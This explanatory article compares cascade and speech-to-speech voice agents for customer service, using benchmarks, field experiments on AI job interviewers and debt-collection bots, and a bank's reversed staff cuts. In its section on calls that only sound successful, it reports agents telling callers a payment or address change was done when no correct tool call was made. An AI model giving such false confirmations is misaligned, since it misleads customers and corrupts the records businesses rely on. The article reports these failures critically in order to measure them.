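A voice agent acts on an amount within seconds, often while the customer is still on the line, whereas someone who doubts an amount in a transcript can replay the recording. Most agents use one of two designs. A cascade uses separate models to recognise the speech, decide what to do and turn the reply into sound. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces a spoken reply directly.

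### One billing call, step by step

Suppose a customer calls her electricity company to pay $65.52 of an overdue bill. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) presents VAmoS Energy, a test built from calls like this one. The steps below follow the rules of the test's simulated billing line.

A cascade must first detect when the customer has finished speaking. A common method is to use a voice activity detector and wait for a fixed period of silence. If that period is half a second and the customer pauses for longer while giving an account number, the agent replies to an incomplete number. A longer wait prevents this but delays every reply. The agent can also respond to sounds that need no answer, such as an "mm-hmm" or a remark to someone else in the room.

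The recogniser then transcribes her words, and the language model receives only this text. If the recogniser mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", no later stage of the cascade can check the text against the audio.

Before the agent can access a caller's account, it needs the account number, the caller's full name and one more detail, such as a postal code. It sends these to a verification tool, which compares them with the company's records and returns only whether they match. The tool therefore returns the same result when the agent mishears a digit as when an impostor guesses wrong. After three failures it accepts no more attempts, so a genuine customer whose details were misheard can't get into her account.

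Once the caller has passed, the language model chooses among sixteen tools, including separate tools for listing bills, taking payments and setting up instalments. It writes a short command with the tool's name and the values to use, here a payment of 65.52. It can pick the wrong tool or use the right one at the wrong time. If the customer promises to pay on Friday, for instance, the agent mustn't record a payment today.

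The billing system carries out the command and returns a result. It may decline the payment, or change the account by the wrong amount because the command contained a wrong number. *Entity Exchange in the Wild* (Jain and Kumar) points out that wrongly extracted details in contact-centre calls can trigger unwanted database updates. Calls can also fail when callers change their minds. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that still carry out a plan made before the caller corrected an order number.

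Finally, the language model writes a sentence and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The sentence should match the billing system's result, but the model can write "your payment has gone through" when no payment exists. The customer may also talk over a correct answer and miss part of it, even though the agent's records show the full answer was given.

### The same call with a speech-to-speech model

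A speech-to-speech model receives the customer's voice directly. If she pauses after the fourth digit of her account number, the model can use her intonation as well as the silence to predict whether more digits are coming. Many of these models are also full-duplex, meaning they keep listening while they speak, so they can stop when she interrupts.

The model can still mishear a digit. The mistake may be harder to find, because the model doesn't need a written transcript to produce its answer, and any transcript the company keeps may differ from what the model acted on. Verification, tool choice and the account change work as they do in a cascade and can fail in the same ways.

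OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that each handoff between models in a cascade adds delay and can lose timing or context. GPT-Live-1 is a single model that listens and speaks, but it can still hand off difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. A customer can keep talking to the voice model while the text model works on a billing request, but if she changes the request, the text model may still be working on the old one.

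A system with a voice model can still include a separate recogniser. Wang and colleagues' system uses one to transcribe the caller's words, so that the text model gets the name or number as spoken instead of the voice model's paraphrase. An error in that transcript has the same effect as in a cascade.

Speech-to-speech models tend to answer sooner than cascades assembled from separate components, though not always. In VAmoS Energy, the median wait between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply ranged from 1.6 to 2.7 seconds across six speech-to-speech systems and from 2.0 to 5.3 seconds across five cascades. The fastest cascade answered sooner than Grok Voice, the system that completed the most calls.

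Agents often fill a long wait with phrases such as "one moment". On one platform, Vapi, the simulated caller tended to hang up on hearing these phrases, despite instructions to wait. Real customers might be more or less patient.

### How small errors add up

An automated agent must recognise every character of an account number correctly, so longer numbers are more likely to fail. With 99% accuracy per character and independent errors, it gets a 16-character number fully right with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Roughly one caller in seven therefore fails verification at the first attempt. Raising the accuracy per character to 99.9% raises the probability of getting the whole number right to 98%.

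Real errors aren't independent, since a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole number. Suppose that 90% of callers have perfect lines and the other 10% have lines on which each character is right 90% of the time. The average accuracy is still 99%, but now

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.92

so 92% of numbers are fully right at the first attempt. All the failures fall on one group of callers, whose numbers come out right only 19% of the time.

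A second attempt also helps less when errors are concentrated on bad lines. If errors are independent, asking everyone who fails to repeat the number raises the success rate from 85% to 98%. With the bad lines, the rate rises only from 92% to 93%, because the second attempt uses the same line. Even after three attempts, more than half of the callers with bad lines would still fail. The agent needs another way to get the number from them, such as the phone's keypad.

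### The same service tasks by text and by voice

The agent can also make mistakes when every word is recognised correctly. *τ-Voice*, a 2026 benchmark by Ray, Dhandhania, Barres and Narasimhan, allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of failure, because text agents had already attempted the same tasks. It contains 278 customer-service tasks from an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A language model writes the caller's lines and a synthetic voice speaks them. A task counts as complete if the database ends up in the correct state.

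The researchers ran each voice system twice. The clean run had clear audio, standard American voices and orderly turn-taking. The realistic run added noise, varied accents, gaps in the sound, interruptions and remarks meant for other people.

| Agent | Text | Clean voice | Realistic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51% | 38% |
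| OpenAI | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google | – | 31% | 26% |

xAI's voice system did best on realistic calls, but it completed fewer than half as many as GPT-5 completed by text, a gap of 47 points. Mishearing probably accounts for the smaller part of that gap, since 31 of those points separate GPT-5 from GPT-4.1, which also received perfect text but doesn't work through a problem before answering. GPT-4.1 scored only three points higher than the best voice system did in clean audio. This division is rough because nobody knows how well xAI's voice model would have reasoned from text.

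Two people examined 91 failed calls. The tasks were ones that text agents had completed but most voice agents hadn't, or that most voice agents had completed only in clean audio. The reviewers attributed 14 failures to the simulated caller and 77 to the agent. Among the agent's failures, 29 began with faulty reasoning, 26 with a transcription error and 12 with something the agent made up. The other 10 were timeouts or silence from the agent.

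Verification was the most common obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they couldn't proceed without a match. In *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributes 94.8% of failures to poor general conversational skills rather than a lack of industry knowledge, so an agent that fails at an airline would probably fail in much the same way at an electricity company.

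All three companies' systems had trouble with turn-taking in the realistic calls. OpenAI's answered fastest, after 0.9 seconds, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds and remarks that needed no answer. xAI's ignored 57% of them but interrupted the caller on 84% of turns. Google's interrupted less often than xAI's, but it left nearly a third of turns unanswered.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

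These scores are already out of date. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for one released in April 2026. Most of that rise came in about two months, when xAI added explicit reasoning to its voice model. By October, GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra had reached 81.7%, according to Wang and colleagues' table of the public leaderboard. That score is fairly compared with 38%, because the leaderboard lists the original systems at their realistic scores.

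GPT-6 Astra's voice score is within four points of the 85% text score, but the text score comes from GPT-5 and other models of its generation, which are older than Astra. The difference therefore doesn't measure the current gap between voice and text agents. A fair comparison would give Astra the same 278 tasks in writing.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave GPT-Live-1 with Astra 74.5%, based on a single trial. Phonic 1 ranked first with 79.9%, and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second version of τ-Voice with fewer tasks and a different simulated caller, and warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

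Turn-taking has improved at least as much. On recorded samples that test pauses, interruptions and responses like "mm-hmm", a Google voice model from December 2025 scored 44.0%, and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Live, scored 96.1%. The samples don't test how an agent handles other people talking in the background.

### Several requests and a television

VAmoS Energy does include background talk, and its results are much lower. Meyer and colleagues connected fourteen voice systems to a simulated billing line and ran each one three times on 100 calls, for 4,200 calls in all. Another AI model played the callers, some calm and some angry, who each made two to four requests. An agent completed a call only if it left the account alone until verification succeeded, made exactly the right changes and met every other requirement, such as quoting the instalment amount before setting up a payment plan.

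The researchers excluded 402 calls affected by faults in the test, such as a simulated caller who skipped a request. On the remaining 3,798 calls, completion rates ranged from 17.3% for a cascade built with the Pipecat toolkit to 44.7% for Grok Voice. Gemini 3.8 Live reached 40.1% and GPT-Live-1 reached 39.2%, both too close to Grok Voice to rank the three with certainty.

Background speech reduced call completion the most. Agents completed 38.7% of calls with no background noise, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. In the logs, agents answered the broadcast, treated its words as the caller's, or cancelled their own replies.

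The television wasn't especially loud. The researchers set its average energy to 0.3% of a reference level for speech, the same as for the street noise, which did no measurable harm. The words on the television seem to be the problem, since a system built to react to speech has to work out whose speech it is. Better settings would probably help some of the agents, because Meyer and colleagues wrote the connecting software themselves and ran at least two systems without noise reduction.

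The scores elsewhere are low partly because the researchers chose difficult calls. They began with 112 single requests, of which a trial agent completed 94, or 84%. They then joined requests into longer calls, estimated the difficulty of each combination from further trials, and kept 100 difficult ones. They estimated an average success rate of 27% for these calls, and the fourteen systems averaged 29.1%. An electricity company whose customers mostly make one request per call should expect a much higher rate from the same agents.

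Longer calls are harder because one failed request fails the whole call. The second column below shows what would happen if each request independently had the trial agent's 84% chance of success.

| Requests in the call | Expected from multiplication | Trial agent | Fourteen systems on the final calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | – |
| 2 | 70% | 74% | 56% |
| 3 | 59% | 63% | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 24% |

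Multiplication predicts the trial agent's results well for two and three requests, but not for four. When a caller confirmed an action and then raised another request, agents sometimes lost track of the confirmed action, which would make long calls fail more often than multiplication predicts. The four-request calls may also have contained harder requests, because the researchers tested only some of the possible combinations.

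The agents did best at access control. In 99.0% of calls with a verdict, the agent neither used the account tools nor revealed anything before verifying the caller, but it made the right account changes in only 54.8%. The 99.0% is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that never manages to verify anyone also passes that check.

The verification tool also accepted names that sounded like the right one, and about three in ten of the successful calls depended on this. A company that requires exact spelling would have rejected those customers, but matching names this loosely means relying more on other security questions.

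Results also varied between attempts. The median system succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 100 tasks, each tried three times, partly because the background noise changed. *DuplexWorld* (2026), another benchmark for voice agents, therefore uses a stricter score based on the probability that several runs of the same scenario all succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run would succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time (0.8³).

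### Why one model can score 45% or 95%

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid human participants called two unnamed agents about the same everyday matter and said which they preferred. Fifteen of the scenarios required the agent to act, such as by ordering two pizzas for less than $45 or booking a dental check-up. An agent succeeded if it made the correct final tool call.

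Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 took part in this test, τ-Voice and VAmoS Energy, with very different results.

| Test | Callers | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Agent Arena | Paid participants | One everyday order or booking | 94.7% |
| τ-Voice | Simulated | Airline, retail and telecoms problems | 62.5% |
| VAmoS Energy | Simulated | Two to four billing requests, chosen for difficulty | 44.7% |

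The arena's test is the closest to an ordinary simple call, but it doesn't measure real customer service either. The participants had no money at stake and no history with the company. Artificial Analysis left out conversations in which participants abandoned or changed their task, as real customers often do.

Neither design does better in every comparison. In the arena, ElevenLabs' standard cascade completed 90.5% of its tasks, one percentage point behind the speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-2.1. In VAmoS Energy, the five assembled cascades scored between 17.3% and 29.4%, and the six speech-to-speech systems between 25.6% and 44.7%. However, most of the cascades used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model. ElevenLabs' cascade used the same model and still scored 36.4%, ahead of two speech-to-speech systems.

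### Calls that only sound successful

A customer on the phone can't see whether the agent has done what it says. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) had failed the test. The caller accepted assurances such as "your payment is recorded" without knowing whether the agent had recorded the right amount, or anything at all. Ray and colleagues also found false assurances in τ-Voice, where one agent told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool.

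The 54.2% includes other kinds of failure. An agent that enabled paperless billing without first confirming the email address also failed, even if the address was right and the customer got what she wanted. In three of the tasks, the caller had missed an instalment but her ordinary bill was up to date. Every agent checked the bill but not the instalment plan, so it reported that nothing was overdue.

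The figure also depends heavily on how hard the calls are. Agents completed 29.1% of all calls but 45.8% of those that satisfied the caller, so satisfaction was some evidence of success. If an agent completed 95% of its calls and every caller was satisfied, only 5% of satisfied callers would be mistaken. The results therefore don't imply that half of all satisfied customers would be wrong in ordinary service.

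People can also mistake a failed call for a successful one. In the arena's August results, participants liked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best in its fastest setting, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sounded as though the action was complete when the final tool call had failed. Participants generally preferred models that answered quickly. Speed is easy to notice during a call, but a customer may not discover a missing booking until she arrives at the dentist's. A survey at the end of the call would not detect the error, and neither would the containment rate, which counts every call that ends without a transfer to a person.

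### Mishearing, reasoning and timing

A failed call alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or handled it badly. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by giving the same agent the same instructions in writing and by voice. A recogniser or an audio-capable language model first turned the speech into text, so the agent's abilities stayed constant. The agent carried out the tasks on a computer, some with typed commands and some through an ordinary desktop.

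| How the agent got its instructions | Typed-command tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 40.8% | 61.8% |
| In writing, reworded to suit speech | 36.4% | – |
| By voice, through Parakeet | 24.2% | 56.3% |
| By voice, through Whisper | – | 56.1% |
| By voice, through Gemini | 40.8% | 58.9% |

On the desktop tasks, the agent failed 38% of the time with perfect text, and speech added three to six points to that. Most failures would have happened without any voice interface. (Gemini was itself the agent for these tasks, and in the last row it received the audio directly.)

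The spoken instructions for the typed-command tasks averaged nearly two minutes and were full of file names and paths. The agent scored 12 points lower with Parakeet than with the reworded text. With Gemini it scored four points higher, but this is probably chance, since scores varied by two to four points between runs. The choice of recogniser can therefore affect whether using speech instead of text lowers an agent's score a lot or hardly at all.

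Word error rate was a poor guide to these losses, as it was for account numbers and addresses. Across 500 combinations of task and interface, word accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 with task completion. The correlation was 0.35 for a simple count of the graded instructions preserved in the transcript, and 0.47 for a score that applied the task's own grading rules to those instructions.

Talk2Agent measures only the harm caused by misrecognized words. People or a synthetic voice read from scripts in reasonable conditions, and nobody interrupted or had to prove their identity. On a phone call, a voice interface can also do harm by answering too early or leaving the model too little time for reasoning. The November scores for GPT-Live-1 on τ-Voice suggest how much reasoning matters. With Astra as the text model behind it, the system completed 74.5% of tasks, and with the cheaper Sol on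 a lower reasoning setting, it completed 59.3%. The voice model was the same in both cases, but Artificial Analysis ran each pairing only once.

The software that connects the parts also affects how many calls an agent completes. Two cascades in VAmoS Energy used the same recogniser, language model and synthetic voice, but the one built with LiveKit completed 29.4% of calls and the one built with Pipecat 17.3%, a difference too large to be chance. LiveKit's typical reply came a second later, so it may have cut callers off less often, but Meyer and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

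Wang and colleagues report a far larger effect. Their coordinating software, Jarvis, keeps a numbered version of each request and discards any plan or result based on an outdated version. When they replaced Alibaba's Qwen Audio Agent with Jarvis and kept the same voice and text models, the number of τ-Voice tasks completed rose from 29 to 192 out of 278.

That comparison makes Jarvis look better than it should, because the Alibaba software hadn't completed any task that required a change to the database. With two other voice models, the totals rose only from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33. Simulated callers rarely change a request while the agent is working on it, so outdated plans can't explain most of the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to fewer lost requests and more accurate values in the commands. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) is a better test of timing, because its callers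 withdraw, add and reorder requests during a task.

### No human operator has taken these tests

None of these tests includes a score for a human operator. τ-Voice compares voice agents with text agents, Talk2Agent compares speech with writing, and the other two compare AI systems with one another. People took part in the arena only as callers.

GPT-5's 85% score by text cannot substitute for a human score, because GPT-5 received every name and email address correctly spelled, while a person answering the phone has to hear them over the same line as the voice agent. A person may also be slower to look up a rule and may forget to quote a figure before setting up a payment plan, which VAmoS Energy counts as a failure. But most people can distinguish a customer's voice from a television, so trained staff would probably score far higher than 8.6% on the television calls, though nobody has tested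 this.

Even a perfect operator might not score 100%. No system solved the three VAmoS tasks about a missed instalment, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown those tasks can be solved. To find out, they would have to give trained operators the same tools, rules and simulated callers as the agents and grade both the same way.

Without such a score, a company can't work out what it would gain or lose by replacing its staff. If an agent fails 20% of calls and the staff fail 5%, replacing the staff adds 15 failed calls in every hundred. If the staff fail 25%, replacing them removes five.

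## Automated callers compared with human callers in real businesses

Two large experiments at companies randomly assigned people to a human or an automated caller, with opposite results. Job applicants in the Philippines who were interviewed by an AI voice agent in 2025 received more offers than those interviewed by a recruiter. In China a few years earlier, borrowers repaid less when an automated debt collector called them than when a person did. Neither experiment involved answering customers' questions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a well-known case for that kind of call, but its evidence was much weaker.

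### Job interviews by phone

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The study randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. The agent used speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis in sequence. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

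The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as shift times, previous jobs and career goals. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
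| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed after a month. Among those who started, about 82% of both groups stayed for the month. The firm gained because it made more offers and more of the people who accepted them started work.

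The extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse workers. *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a revised version by Jabarian and Henkel, reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. It attributes the gains to what it calls controlled variance, meaning that the agent's interviews were more uniform than the recruiters' but still adapted to each applicant. When 131 recruiters each interview slightly differently, some of the variation between applicants' interviews comes from the recruiters. A caller that asks everyone the same things removes some of that variation, which helps most when the interview has a fixed structure and there are thousands of applicants.

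The median AI interview covered nine topics, and the median human interview covered five. This gap overstates how often recruiters forgot topics. They ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI agent did so in 7%. Full interviews, defined as those with at least eight topics and a natural opening and close, made up 42% of the agent's interviews and 39% of the recruiters'.

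The early endings also suggest another explanation for the extra offers. Some applicants a recruiter would have turned away after two minutes may have completed an interview with the agent and then impressed the person who reviewed it.

Recruiters also judged their own interviews firsthand, but judged the agent's from a recording and a transcript. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores, yet relied on those scores less and on the language test more. The experiment therefore compares two ways of dividing up the work, and doesn't show that the agent could choose staff by itself. About a quarter of the applicants assigned to recruiters had applied in person and were due a face-to-face interview, so it isn't purely a comparison of phone calls either.

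PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study was complete, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

### Crashes, refusals and slower decisions

Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to sort the transcripts of 34,109 applications by how the interview went. The agent crashed in 7% of AI interviews, and the applicant refused to continue with an AI in another 5%, so roughly one AI interview in eight failed for a reason that can't arise with a human interviewer. Ordinary phone trouble was about as common with the agent (11%) as with recruiters (10%).

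The 9.73% offer rate covers everyone assigned to the agent, including the people it lost in this way, so the agent did better than the human callers even with its failures counted. But a recruiter with thousands of applicants can accept losing some of them more easily than a bank can accept a crash while a customer is reporting a stolen card.

Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78% picked the agent. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the agent could interview them at any hour, even right after the invitation. Those who picked the agent had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. A company that offers customers the same choice shouldn't compare the two groups' results as if customers had been assigned at random.

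The agent reached applicants sooner, but a longer wait for an offer decision after the interview cancelled out the time saved. Among people hired after applying remotely, the median wait was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the agent and 19 with a recruiter.

Whether the agent saves money depends on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. With a set-up cost of $10,000, the number of interviews needed to break even at the lowest AI price is

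10,000 / (2.48 − 1.30) ≈ 8,475

At the highest AI price, the agent never pays for itself there, but in a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, it does so after about 3,000 interviews. These rough estimates are based on list prices and leave out any extra work for recruiters who have to review interviews they didn't conduct.

### Debt collection by scripted machines

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an earlier generation of automated callers, which a Chinese online lender used to collect debts that fell overdue between April 2021 and late 2022. The software sorted each reply from the borrower into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time, and answered from a template. Its synthetic voice was easy to recognise as a machine's.

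For the experiment, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. Automated callers phoned half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. Human callers phoned the other half from the start. Choi and colleagues measured repayment as a share of the overdue amount, counting later payments slightly less.

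| Days overdue | Shortfall in repayment when machines called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

By the fifth day, borrowers called only by people had repaid about half of what they owed, while those who had received four days of automated calls had repaid about 38%. Most of the gap closed soon after people took over the calls. A year later the gap was small, about 7 yuan on a debt of 1,000, but it's odd that four days of automated calls should still make a difference after nearly a year of human ones. The borrowers who had received automated calls were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

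The lender left debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) outstanding to automated callers almost permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it. The automated callers were 9 points behind after a month and still 5 points behind after a year.

Mishearing doesn't seem to be the main cause. The software gave up because of noise or a strong accent in only 0.4% of calls, although that figure leaves out calls where it misheard words without detecting a problem. The larger difference was in promises to pay. Machines got one 21 percentage points less often than people did in the first call a borrower answered, and borrowers who promised a machine were 20 points less likely to pay that day than those who promised a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

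Human callers gained some of their advantage by putting more pressure on borrowers, which few borrowers would consider better service. Callers could ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, and by the fourth day of calls human callers did this far more often than automated ones. In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to these contacts before the fifth day, and the day-four gap fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Human callers also rang back sooner, which accounts for perhaps 1.7 points of the 9-point gap on the first day.

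Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first, but they caught up within days or weeks. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the lasting loss is specific to automated calls. They also concede that even these weaker human calls were far more effective than the software's, so a person as ineffective as the software might have caused the same lasting loss.

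### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is what the caller wanted. An applicant hopes to get the job and so has good reason to answer fully, while a borrower would rather keep the money. Consistency helps when a caller asks thousands of people the same questions. Getting borrowers to pay depends more on their sense of obligation, which put the machine at a disadvantage.

The lender's software also had to fit an unexpected answer into a category, whereas a language model can follow it up. The lender upgraded the software several times, mainly to improve how it recognized and understood speech. The most effective upgrade raised day-five repayment by 3 points, but most of the gap with human callers remained. Human callers then collected less from day six because the easier borrowers had already paid. Every version relied on scripts, so these results are weak evidence about what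 a 2026 voice agent would achieve.

A 2019 study by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues describe, suggests that what a caller asks for matters, whatever the technology. Automated callers using old software did as well as proficient human callers when they offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. When the machine began by disclosing what it was, its success rate fell by 80%. But disclosure alone can't explain the contrast between the two experiments, because the interview agent also disclosed what it was.

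The third difference is that a recruiter could replay an interview after the call and correct a misheard answer before it affected anyone, while the debt collector had to get its result during the call. A customer who calls to change an address wants the call to go well, as a job applicant does, but if the agent updates the account itself, nobody checks its work as the recruiter could. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's own caution that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

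### A disputed fall in calls at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put a voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* reports that the bot identified and verified callers and handled balance checks. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. Its reason, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

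The staff's union disputed this and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members describe rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders told to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would go on for months.

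A fall of 2,000 calls a week is small for a bank of this size. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that the contact centre receives about 50,000 phone calls a day, or 250,000 to 350,000 a week, depending on how many days are that busy. The claimed saving was therefore less than 1% of calls, and normal variation from week to week could hide or produce a change of that size.

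The number of jobs is also hard to reconcile with the number of calls. Information Age reports that the bank has 2,400 contact centre staff, or roughly 100 to 150 calls a week for each person. At that rate, 2,000 calls a week would occupy 14 to 19 people rather than 45. This estimate is rough, since the call volume figure dates from a year later and may include calls that no person answered. The bot may also have shortened other calls by verifying customers before staff picked up.

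Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose customers were making 5,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them. The bot would have spared staff 2,000 calls a week, but they would still have taken 3,000 more than before. A before-and-after count can't separate the two effects, but the bank could have done so by sending a random share of callers to the bot and the rest straight to staff, then counting how many in each group needed a person.

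Companies do run such tests on text chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 randomly selected customer service workers and about 681,000 chats. One group of workers supervised an AI agent on suitable chats. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent with websites' own live-chat staff. Under a rule set beforehand, the AI counts as no worse than the staff only if the results rule out a sales rate more than 10% below theirs. A bank could set a similar limit for problems solved by phone.

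The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but neither the reversal nor the figure of 2,000 measures how well the bot handled the calls it took.

### How the usual measures can mislead

Call centres commonly track the containment rate, the average length of a call and customers' satisfaction. All three can improve while the service solves fewer problems. For example, a benefits office might receive 1,000 calls, each about one problem, and try its voice agent in two settings. In one, the agent transfers anyone who asks for a person, and in the other, it makes callers try several more times first.

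| | Easy transfer | Hard transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls transferred to staff | 400 | 200 |
| Problems solved by staff | 360 | 180 |
| Problems solved by the agent alone | 540 | 600 |
| **Total problems solved** | **900** | **780** |
| Containment rate | 60% | 80% |
| Average call length | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Satisfied callers in the survey | 90% | 93% |

The second setting looks better on every measure the office tracks, yet 120 more people go without help. Containment rises because a caller who gives up counts the same as one who gets an answer. The average call gets shorter because fewer calls reach staff, and those take eight minutes in this example while the others take three. Satisfaction goes up because 160 of the callers with unsolved problems hang up before the survey, so 780 of the 840 people who answer it are satisfied.

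Repeat calls further distort the containment rate. If a customer calls three times without success and reaches a person on the fourth, three of the four calls count as contained, which gives a rate of 75% even though the customer needed staff all along.

In the lender's field experiment, automated calls were shorter than staff calls, at 28 seconds against 47 for the first call a borrower answered, and collected less money. In the interview field experiment, applicants' willingness to recommend the firm averaged 8.97 out of 10 after AI interviews and 8.84 after human ones, although one AI interview in eight had crashed or ended in a refusal. Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and those whose interviews had crashed may well have been less inclined to.

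Commonwealth Bank now publishes a figure of this kind for its text service. In May 2026 it resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations within the messaging channel, according to Tarre. How much that means depends on how the bank defines "resolved". If it counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer stops typing, the figure includes people who gave up and phoned instead.

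### Mistakes by human call staff

The interview study used the same rules to classify the recruiters' and the agent's transcripts, so it comes close to scoring both in the same way. Recruiters completed a full interview 39% of the time and the agent 42%, but many of the recruiters' shorter interviews were deliberately short. Neither figure measures how often an interviewer misunderstood an answer.

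Human callers can also fail in ways that a count of misheard words doesn't measure. In the applicants' survey, 5.98% of those interviewed by a recruiter reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the agent. Only a few dozen applicants across both groups reported this, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The debt collectors' records allow a more direct check on accuracy, at least for the machines. After each call, the lender's system recorded whether the borrower had promised to pay. A research assistant read 200 transcripts of automated calls without seeing the machine's verdict. Of 100 calls recorded as promises, 16 contained no promise, and of 100 recorded as having none, five did contain one. The machines recorded a promise in 44% of first answered calls, so the share of wrong records was about

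0.44 × 16% + 0.56 × 5% ≈ 10%

Human collectors also recorded false promises to pay. They had an incentive to do so, since a promise let them keep the case for another day and earn credit if the borrower paid. The lender used AI to flag suspected false promises, had human examiners confirm them, and fined collectors 300 yuan for each one, when their average monthly salary was about 5,000 yuan. The size of the fine suggests the lender took the problem seriously, but the research assistant checked only the machines' calls, so that check can't show whether the staff's records were more accurate.

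## What errors do to customers and to records

A misheard word does harm when someone acts on it, often several steps after the call. Software summarises the transcript, staff or a voice agent copy details from the summary into a database, and colleagues who never heard the call read the database months later. The table shows what happens to "please do not cancel my order" at an imaginary shop when the speech recogniser writes "now" instead of "not".

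| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Call | "Please do not cancel my order" |
| Transcript | "please do now cancel my order" |
| Summary | Customer asked for immediate cancellation |
| Database field | Status: cancelled by customer |
| Action | Refund issued, goods back in stock |
| Later reader | Complaints officer finds that the customer cancelled |

A transcription error can leave odd wording in the transcript, which might prompt a careful reader to play the recording. The summary replaces the odd phrase with ordinary English, and the database field omits the wording altogether. When the customer calls to ask where her parcel is, everything on the screen conflicts with what she says.

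### Customers on the phone

Customers rarely see the transcript of a call, so few could prove that a misheard word sent a payment to the wrong place. Some of the cases below come from text chat or from data people typed in, where the customer could see what had gone wrong.

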